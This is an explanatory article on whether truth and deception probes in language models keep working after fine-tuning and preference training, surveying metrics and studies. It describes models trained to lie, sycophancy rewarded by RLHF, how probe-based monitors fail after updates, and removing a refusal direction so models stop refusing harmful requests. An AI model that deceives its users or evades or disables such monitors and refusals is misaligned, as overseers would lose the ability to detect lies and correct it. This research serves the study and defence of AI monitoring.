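# Do honesty-related internal features survive fine-tuning and preference training?

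## What are honesty-related internal features, and what could further training do to them?

Honesty-related internal features are patterns in the numbers inside a language model that differ between true and false statements, or between honest and deceptive answers. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers for each prediction. Since 2022, researchers have shown that a simple classifier given only these numbers can often correctly classify a sentence the model has just processed as true or false. This raised hopes for a lie detector that uses the model's internal numbers instead of relying on the model's answers.

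A company may fit a detector to one version of a model and release a further-trained version a month later, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Whether the detector still works depends on how the training changed the internal pattern it relies on.

### From activations to a truth direction

A model cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using that token and the ones before it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and token an activation. They usually take it from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer adds to. Because later tokens can't affect earlier ones, the activation at the first word of "The earth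 is round" contains no information about the rest of the sentence. Most researchers therefore use the activation at the last word or the full stop.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that someone trains on activations. The simplest recipe comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They fed labelled statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" to Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded one activation per statement. Then they averaged the true ones (μ⁺), averaged the false ones (μ⁻) and subtracted:

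θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is the truth direction. The score of a new statement with activation x is θ·x, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2), θ would be (2, −1) and the midpoint between the groups would score 2.5. A new statement at (2.5, 1) would score 4, which is above the midpoint and therefore on the true side.

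Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers would find a "truth direction" in any model. Their probes separated true from false statements perfectly on Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights, but scored at or near chance when the weights were random. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects the model's verdicts. They added θ, computed from statements about cities, to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the TRUE-or-FALSE verdict about 85% of the way to its verdict for true statements. A direction fitted to the same city data by logistic regression, a standard classifier, moved it only 33% of the way.

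*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a text predictor would have such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so a model that separates the two predicts the following text better. In the paper's experiments with a one-layer toy model, the model memorised facts first and developed the linear separation later.

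Using a probe as a monitor requires a threshold, the score at which the monitor fires. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or honest cases that trigger it. AUROC (also written AUC), which needs no threshold, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when the threshold is set to keep false positives rare. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth probe reached a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it typically caught only half of the positive cases.

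### Four things a probe may be reading

The sentence "Paris is in Egypt" is false, and any competent model presumably treats it as false. If a user typed it, the model has asserted nothing. If the model wrote it because the user asked for a wrong answer, the model has asserted something it treats as false, but nobody is being misled. It is deception in the full sense only if the model wrote the sentence to plant a false belief. The example involves four properties: whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, whether the model is asserting something it treats as false, and whether it intends to mislead.

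Whether a statement is true and whether the model believes it differ whenever the model is wrong about the world. Researchers avoid this by using facts so easy that the model almost certainly has them right, but then their data cannot show which property the probe picked up. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list other properties that would fit the same labels, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". They also note that activations can be informative without amounting to a belief. If your uncle is reliably wrong about the stock market, you can forecast it well by reversing what he tells you, but your forecasts are not his opinions. A pattern counts as the model's own belief only if the model uses it, which steering experiments like Marks and Tegmark's can test.

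*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) acknowledges that whether language models have beliefs is still debated. In practice, researchers use consistent answers as a substitute for belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for instance, samples five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role, with no incentive to lie, and counts a stable answer as its "default belief". The phrase "treats as true" need only mean that the model answers consistently in this way.

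Lying requires the model to assert something it believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts a transcript as containing a knowing falsehood when the model's final response does this. A truth probe tests for the belief but not the assertion, so a myth that the model merely quotes can also score as false. A probe can also miss lies. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that a truth direction learned from single statements worked on short conversations that ended in a falsehood but failed when the conversation continued after it.

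Training also makes it harder to label a model's false statements as lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still treats the sky as blue. Training may instead have led it to treat the sky as green, or to repeat the claim automatically. The paper surveyed seven families of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

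Intent is the hardest of the four. Someone can deceive with a literal truth. In an example from *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Alice tells Bob that she saw Jim in the cafeteria but omits that she also saw him leave. A model can also give false answers without intending to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. This looks more like a reflex, such as an opossum playing dead, than a plan to make Alice believe something. Telling the two apart requires varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour follows the target's beliefs, and few datasets include such tests. The literature's "deception probes" therefore usually detect knowing falsehood or an instruction to lie.

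### How truth probes led to deception probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, began without any truth labels. They answered each yes-no question both ways and looked for a direction along which the two probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, added up to one without both sitting at a half. The quantity they minimised was

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

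The first term penalizes inconsistent answers, and the second penalizes uncommitted ones. Averaged over five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When the researchers began one model's prompts with wrongly answered questions, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's held steady.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, getting average accuracies of 71% and 83% on two models. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model and also tested it on sentences negated with "not". Accuracy was around 82% on scientific facts but about 40% or lower on negated versions of those facts.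 That is worse than guessing, so the probe had not learned to detect truth.

Marks and Tegmark got better results by fitting probes on statements together with their opposites and by using larger models. *Truth is Universal* reported 94% accuracy on simple statements with a classifier designed to handle negation. Bao and colleagues attributed much of the original failure to the models themselves. Probes fitted on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

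According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear deception probe on statements of fact, labelled by whether the accompanying system prompt encouraged honesty or deception. They scored each response by averaging over its tokens, and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary, harmless chat answers would be flagged. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

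### What each stage of training rewards

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is correct. It produces a base model, and the training stages that follow are called post-training. Laboratories repeat and interleave these stages, but the usual order is as follows.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model on example answers by raising the probability the model gives to each token in them. When the examples pair instructions with good responses, this is called instruction tuning. SFT trains the model to imitate the examples, including any mistakes in them.

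Preference training comes next, and uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to score well on it, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods reward answers that raters approve of, and Burns and colleagues pointed out that if raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong, a model can learn to give wrong answers that look right. Agreeing with the user, known as sycophancy, can be rewarded for much the same reason.

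Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the rater with a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs tests on code. This ties the reward to correctness, but only for what the program checks, so a misleading explanation doesn't lower the reward for code that passes its tests.

Later fine-tuning may reward any behavior, since whoever holds the weights chooses the data. People often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA that is added to it, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Such a small correction could still damage a feature, because even a rank-one correction can, in principle, cancel a matrix's whole contribution along one direction.

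None of these objectives includes a term for activations. Unless developers train against a probe, the truth direction changes only as a side effect, and it is partly protected as long as producing well-rewarded text depends on it.

### Five possible fates

A frozen probe is fitted at one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and applied unchanged to a later one. A refit probe is trained afresh on the later checkpoint. Comparing the two probes, and using more direct measures of similarity, helps distinguish the possible outcomes of further training.

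Further training may leave the feature unchanged. True and false statements then still separate along the same direction and around the same midpoint, so the old probe and its threshold still work.

Training may also shift the scores. If it adds roughly the same vector to every activation, every score moves by roughly the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC barely change, but the old threshold no longer gives the intended false positive rate. With normally distributed scores and a threshold set for 1% false positives, a shift of one standard deviation towards the threshold raises that rate to about 9%. A change of prompt format can have the same effect without any training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that moving a truth probe from raw text to chat format changed the offset of the scores but not the direction.

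Further training may also rotate the direction, so that true and false statements are still linearly separable but along a different direction. If the two groups were three standard deviations apart, with equal spread in every direction, a 60-degree rotation would halve the gap that the frozen probe measures and lower its AUROC from 0.98 to about 0.86. A 90-degree rotation would reduce it to chance. In both cases, a refit probe would restore the AUROC to 0.98.

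Erasure means that even a refit probe finds nothing, and it is easy to misdiagnose. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted on the ally conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones. With allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could have been tracking either, and its low score does not show that the model was hiding the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt stated the bit, so this second probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt, but the activations still contained the information. Refitting can also mislead. In another of Jayabahu's tests, only the prompt changed and the weights stayed fixed, yet on one prompt the refit probe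 scored 0.080 where a frozen one scored 0.986.

Finally, the feature may remain while particular statements move from its false side to its true side. A model trained on enough text asserting a falsehood may come to represent it as true, while still representing ordinary facts correctly. A test on ordinary facts alone would miss this change, so *Social Priors* used its frozen direction to test held-out facts and, separately, the claims that training had instilled. If those claims have crossed to the true side, a lie detector built on the truth direction won't flag them when the model repeats them. That would be correct by the definition of lying, but the user would still get a false answer.

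## How can one tell whether a feature is the same before and after training?

Researchers can run the same statements through a model's checkpoints from before and after training and compare the activations for each statement. They can also compare the two checkpoints' truth directions, test the old checkpoint's probe on the new one, or steer one checkpoint with the other's truth direction. These tests respond to different kinds of change, so a feature can pass one and fail another.

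### Frozen and refit probes

The most direct test applies the frozen probe to the new checkpoint. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied monitors for targets such as harmful requests and private data, though not honesty, and measured the damage as

ΔAUC = AUC(h on the new activations) − AUC(h on the old activations)

where h is the frozen probe and both scores come from the same held-out examples. Across 42 of Duan's comparisons, a refit probe recovered a median of 98% of what the frozen probe had lost.

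A two-dimensional example shows what the pair of probes can distinguish. Suppose true statements have mean activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The frozen probe's score is the first entry, and the probe flags a statement as false if the score is below 0. When scores are normally distributed with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

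where the gap is the distance between the two mean scores and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The gap is 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2.83), or 0.998. The probe wrongly flags about 2% of true statements.

If training shifts every activation by −1 along the first axis, the gap stays at 2 and the AUROC at 0.998, but the true statements now centre on 0 and the frozen probe misclassifies half of them. If training instead rotates the means by 60 degrees, they move to (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The gap along the frozen probe's direction shrinks to 1 and its AUROC falls to 0.92, while a refit probe still gets 0.998. If training erases the difference, both means are at (0, 0) and neither probe can do better than chance.

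| Effect of training | Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC | True statements the frozen probe flags | Cosine between old and new directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | 2% | 1 |
| Shift by −1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 50% | 1 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.92 | 0.998 | 16% | 0.5 |
| Erasure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | undefined |

Like AUROC, the cosine doesn't detect the shift. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated such a shift in 64 dimensions, and accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. To detect the shift, Varshney proposes regressing each statement's new score on its old one. In the example, the shift gives a line with slope 1 and intercept −1. If the whole cloud of points rotates, the line has slope 0.5 and passes through the origin.

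How much a frozen probe appears to degrade also depends on what its AUROC is compared with. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted a probe for harmful requests on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, where its AUROC was 0.908. On a successor that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, the frozen probe scored 0.897 and a refit probe 0.930. The frozen probe's AUROC was therefore only 0.011 lower than on the base model, but 0.033 lower than the refit probe's. On some successors, the classes had become easier to separate, so the frozen probe scored higher than it had on the base model but still lower than the refit probe.

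### The cosine between two directions

The commonest comparison is the cosine of the angle between the old direction u and the new direction v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in d dimensions, it averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, checked this by drawing thousands of random directions in 4,096 dimensions and comparing each with the probe direction. The cosine was less than 0.035 in absolute value for 97.5% of them.

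A cosine similarity above chance is very weak evidence that a feature is the same before and after training. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations above chance, yet the two directions are 73 degrees apart. A similarity above chance shows that the directions are related, which is unsurprising when one checkpoint was trained from the other.

A more useful comparison is with the cosine one would get if nothing had changed. That is less than 1, because a mean difference is an estimate from a limited number of examples, and two samples give two slightly different estimates. If a researcher splits a dataset in half and computes a direction from each half, then according to Varshney the expected cosine between them is

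E[cos] ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per class before the split, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. Varshney measured ρ for harmful against harmless prompts in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found values from 33 to 61 across layers. With 256 prompts per class, directions fitted to two halves of the data should then have a cosine between 0.978 and 0.994. A weaker feature would give a much lower cosine. With 100 examples per class, 4,096 dimensions and a ρ of 10, the expected cosine is only 0.38, so finding 0.38 between directions fitted to separate data would be no evidence that the feature had moved.

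If both checkpoints process the same prompts, their estimates share some sampling noise, so an unchanged direction should give a higher cosine between checkpoints than between split halves of the data. But changing the model can also make the new estimate noisier, so Varshney splits the data within the changed model. Varshney tested the direction associated with refusing harmful requests after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits per weight, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965, while the cosine between two halves within the 4-bit model was 0.980. This gap was more than twice the spread across random splits, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999, and the test detected no movement.

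Even a real rotation may not be specific to the feature under study. Tsatsos found that DeepSeek's fine-tuning rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees in four model families. But 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by comparable amounts. The rotation also had little effect on the frozen probe's performance, changing its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.010.

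The frozen probes kept more of the separation between classes than simple geometry predicts. If the classes are two equal round clouds, a probe along the old direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation after a rotation by θ. For Tsatsos's angles, this gives 82–86%, but the frozen probes kept 88–98%. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own weight vector, which usually differs from the difference between the class means, so some of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe ignores.

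The cosine also depends on the coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that one can apply an invertible linear map to a layer's activations and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing the network's function. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but stretching the first coordinate threefold raises it to 0.8. This is less of a problem for a fine-tuned model than for models trained separately, because a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's coordinates. Still, a few coordinates in real models have very large values and dominate the cosine. In one of Tsatsos's models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, so Tsatsos first divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model.

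### The Mahalanobis cosine

Most of the thousands of dimensions in an activation barely vary from one statement to another, and so hardly affect what a probe does. The plain cosine counts them all equally. The Mahalanobis cosine weights them by the data:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. When u and v are the weight vectors of two probes, this is the correlation between their scores on the test data. For the rotated example, the plain cosine between the frozen and refit probes is 0.5 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.79.

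Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on one dataset and tested them on others, all within Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They then compared each probe with one trained on the test dataset. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the first probe's AUROC on the test dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or poorly (0.60 from sycophantic answers to definitions). The activations had 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so most of what the plain cosine compared was noise.

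Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) explain why the fit is so close in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Both the AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine are S-shaped functions of the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by their spread, and their curvature nearly cancels when one is plotted against the other. The fit is looser, with an R² of 0.79, when the reference is a mean-difference direction, the kind used in much of the work on truth directions.

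Both papers compared datasets within one model. The derivation works for any fixed direction, so it should also apply to a frozen probe used on a later checkpoint, but neither paper tested that. The method also needs labelled examples from the new checkpoint, and anyone who has them can compute the frozen probe's AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe failed than for predicting that it will. Like the plain cosine, it can't detect a shift in all the scores.

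### Comparing all the activations at once

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the checkpoints without using any labels. Put the old activations in a matrix X and the new ones in Y, with one row per statement in the same order, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it is high if statements that were close together before training are still close together after it. The measure comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

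Rotating all of the activations leaves CKA at 1, no matter how low the cosine similarities fall. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this property to distinguish a rotation from a change in how the examples relate to one another. The same property is a drawback for monitoring, because a frozen probe can fail completely while CKA stays at 1.

CKA can also miss the loss of the feature itself. It gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) shows that this makes it insensitive to differences in other directions. If the two-dimensional example had a third coordinate, unrelated to truth and with a standard deviation of 5, and training erased only the difference between true and false statements, CKA would still be 0.999. Something close to this happens in practice. Shire and Kim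 compared the base models Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate of their frozen probe for harmful prompts roughly tripled.

CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are more dimensions than examples, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows on random data. With 500 statements and 4,096 dimensions, two matrices of independent random numbers would score about 0.89. A debiased version of the formula corrects this bias. Low scores can mislead too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero between networks that compute the same function.

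Orthogonal Procrustes alignment tests directly whether a rotation explains the change. It looks for the matrix Q, restricted to rotations and reflections, that brings the new activations as close as possible to the old ones:

minimise ‖YQ − X‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

The best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. A researcher can then apply the frozen probe to the rotated activations YQ. If the probe works again, the old arrangement of true and false statements has survived in rotated form. In the example, turning the points back by 60 degrees restores the frozen probe's AUROC to 0.998. If a large mismatch remains after the best rotation, training has also changed the activations in some other way.

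With thousands of dimensions, Q has millions of adjustable parameters and could fit chance patterns in the sample, so researchers should fit it on one set of prompts and test it on another. Duan, who used a similar map to repair outdated monitors, added two controls: a random rotation, and a map fitted after shuffling which old activation was paired with which new one. Both made the monitors much worse, which shows that not just any map would have helped.

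### What a successful refit proves

A high refit AUROC shows that a linear classifier can still extract the labels from the activations, but not that it found the old feature. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on many kinds of truth at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions each classified statements well across the different kinds, though the cosine between any two was zero. One model with fixed weights can therefore have several working truth directions. If later training destroyed the direction the old probe used, a refit probe could succeed by using another. It could also succeed by using something that was never a truth feature, like the copy of the prompt that may have explained Jayabahu's perfect score.

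A good refit does not show that the model uses the information. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along their truth directions while it answered factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, even though general directions are the ones that classify well everywhere. The effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would lower its score on factual questions. Still, this is an example of a direction that classifies truth well but does not steer the model towards correct answers.

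Refitting a probe can also fail when the information is still present, because it may have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The evidence that a feature has survived is strongest when the frozen probe still ranks new statements correctly, its scores correlate with the refit probe's, and the old direction still affects what the model does.

### Steering one checkpoint with another's direction

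That last condition calls for an intervention. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed a mean-difference truth direction t in one checkpoint and added it to the activations h of another:

h̃ = h + λt, with λ = 1 to push towards "true" and λ = −1 to push towards "false"

The model was judging statements as TRUE or FALSE. Let P be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements, and P̃ the same average after steering. The intervention effect is

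IE = (P̃ − P) / (1 − P)

which is 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if the model becomes certain that the false statements are true. If the average goes from −0.8 to 0.64, for instance, the effect is 1.44/1.8, or 0.8. The comparison that matters is between the effect of the borrowed direction and that of the checkpoint's own.

This test can return a negative result. Du and colleagues also tried it on refusal, using harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never refuses. Adding the model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of them, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse 8%.

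A positive result shows that the borrowed direction overlaps with something the new checkpoint uses. It doesn't show that the two checkpoints have the same direction, because many directions can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) reports that perturbations at right angles to a steering vector worked almost as well, across several models and traits. Experimenters should therefore also add a random vector of the same length for comparison, and give the borrowed and native directions equal lengths, since a longer vector changes the activations more. A negative result is also ambiguous. Marks and Tegmark's two directions came from the same data in the same model, yet one changed the verdict much more than the other.

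### Controls

All these tests assume that only the weights have changed, so the prompts, layer, token position and chat format must be the same for both checkpoints. Keeping the layer fixed seems to do little harm for truth probes, since Ying and colleagues found that the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family they tested.

The format is harder to control because chat models normally take messages wrapped in special markers, while base models usually get plain text. When Shire and Kim moved a frozen probe from the base version of the open model OLMo-2 to its supervised fine-tune, the probe flagged safe prompts containing alarming words about ten times as often. But the base model had processed raw text and the fine-tuned model a chat template, so they could not tell whether the weights or the format caused the increase. The template also adds tokens after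 the user's text, so "the last token" may no longer be the end of the statement. Tsatsos avoided the problem by giving raw text to both models, but this meant testing the chat models in a format that nobody uses them in. A base model can process a chat template as ordinary text, so the cleanest design is to run both checkpoints in both formats.

Baselines show what each test would give if the feature were absent. One baseline is to refit the probe on shuffled labels. A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples perfectly, so its training accuracy is uninformative. On held-out examples, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5. A consistently higher score suggests that the test set overlaps with the training set.

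Another check is to score the same statements along random directions. The AUROCs of these directions average about 0.5, but a single direction can score much higher or lower. At the layer where Varshney found the widest separation between harmful and harmless prompts, the classes were about 1.6 standard deviations apart per dimension. If scores are roughly normal, about one random direction in three would have an AUROC above 0.87 or below 0.13. A frozen probe could therefore still score 0.87 on a dataset this easy to separate even if nothing of the original feature remained.

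It also helps to run the comparison on an unchanged model. Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers they checked, but the false-positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its original value at every layer. Hardware differences therefore could not explain the doublings and triplings they saw after real updates.

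## Does the direction for factual truth survive instruction tuning?

The direction for factual truth largely survives instruction tuning for short statements of uncontested fact, at least in models with seven or eight billion parameters. A probe fitted to a base model separates true from false statements in the instruction-tuned version about as well as a probe fitted to that version. But the best evidence comes from one depth in the network, and tests on simple affirmative statements leave some doubt about whether the probe detects truth at all.

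### A base model's probe in the tuned model

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with two models, each trained directly from it. Meta's instruct version went through every stage of post-training, while the other model had only supervised fine-tuning, on the public Tülu 3 instruction data. They also compared the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B-v0.3.

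They used six sets of simple statements, listed in the table below. From five of the sets they computed a mean-difference truth direction, at the last token and at layer 12 of Llama's 32, and used it to classify the statements in the sixth. They did this once with the tuned model's own direction and once with the base model's. They then steered the tuned model with each direction, using a prompt in which four worked examples showed the model how to answer TRUE or FALSE. For Llama's instruct version, the accuracies and the intervention effects of steering were:

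| Test set | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
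| Assorted scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Averaged over the six sets, the base probe was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the instruct model's own probe. On the Tülu model, it was 0.7 points more accurate than that model's own probe, and on Mistral's instruct version it ranged from 0.2 points worse to 4.7 points better.

A probe trained on the base model can beat one trained on the instruction-tuned model because neither was fitted to the topic of the test. The comparison shows that the base model's direction generalises to a new topic about as well as the tuned model's own direction does, but it doesn't show how much better a probe fitted to that topic would do.

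Du and colleagues also tried a supervised fine-tune of Mistral, but left it out because its probe results were no better than guessing. In their other experiments, the same model did well on most of the statement sets when given four examples in the prompt. The direction may therefore not have survived in this model, though a fault in the set-up could also explain the probe results.

Wording is unlikely to explain the transfer. A probe that had learned only which words go with true statements would also transfer, since both checkpoints process the same words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested for this on the true/false datasets of Marks and Tegmark, which include the statements about cities and Spanish words. A classifier given only the words and short phrases of each statement scored close to chance on most of the datasets.

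The base and native directions match even more closely in their steering effects than in their accuracies. On the Tülu model, the base direction's effect was 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the native one's on every set, and on Mistral's instruct version the two differed by at most 0.02. Given "The city of Paris is in China", Llama's instruct version answered FALSE with near certainty. Steering with either direction changed the answer to TRUE, with a probability of 0.94.

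### The refusal direction did not carry over

The same models provide a contrast. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction r by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They then removed it from the activations h at every layer and token:

h̃ = h − r̂(r̂·h), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1

Llama's instruct version refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the Tülu model's direction cut it to 36% and removing the base model's cut it only to 95%. Gemma-2-9B behaved like Llama, with refusals falling from 98% to 0% when its own direction was removed but only to 87% when the base model's was. The small Qwen-1.5-0.5B was an exception, since removing the base model's direction cut its refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing its own.

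In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already has. The three base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions, and both kinds refused only 3% of harmless ones. Using refusal directions taken from the chat versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, they could make the base models refuse more often or stop refusing.

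The results are compatible because Kissane and colleagues transferred the direction from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues did the reverse. If training keeps the old mechanism and adds to it, the chat direction could still work in the base model, but removing the base direction from the chat model would leave the additions in place.

A third model in *Base LLMs refuse too* fits this account. Removing the chat direction stopped Vicuna, a chat version of LLaMA-1-7B, from refusing, but removing the base direction did not. LLaMA-1's training data predate ChatGPT, while newer base models may have learned chat-style refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. LLaMA-1 is also a weaker model, so the cause is uncertain.

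### Why truth might carry over better

One explanation is that little in post-training pushes the model to change how it represents simple facts. As Ravfogel and colleagues argued, separating true from false already helps a base model predict text, and a tuned model still needs the distinction to answer questions correctly. Refusal, by contrast, is much less developed before post-training. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and post-training directly rewarded refusal.

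Another experiment by Du and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran a false statement through the model and replaced its activations with those from a matching true statement, one token and layer at a time, to map where the swap changed the model's true-or-false answer. The maps for Llama's base and instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven statement sets, including one built from facts in the Tülu training data. Swapping activations from the base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but swaps in the other direction often failed. These results suggest that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

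Another explanation is that truth is a property of the statement in the prompt, while refusal is a decision about the response. Tsatsos's frozen probe for harmful prompts fits this explanation, since its AUROC barely fell on DeepSeek's fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal direction also comes from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, yet it failed to control refusals in the instruct model. Recognising a harmful request may therefore survive training better than the step from recognition to refusal. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different fine-tunes and one tested classification while the other tested steering.

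Part of the contrast may also come from the method. For truth, Du and colleagues used the same layer and token position in every Llama checkpoint. For refusal, they used the position that worked best in each model, which was the fourth-to-last token in the base model and the last token in the instruct model. The prompt formats also differed. These differences cannot be the whole explanation, because in Gemma the base and instruct refusal directions came from the same layer and position, and the base direction still failed.

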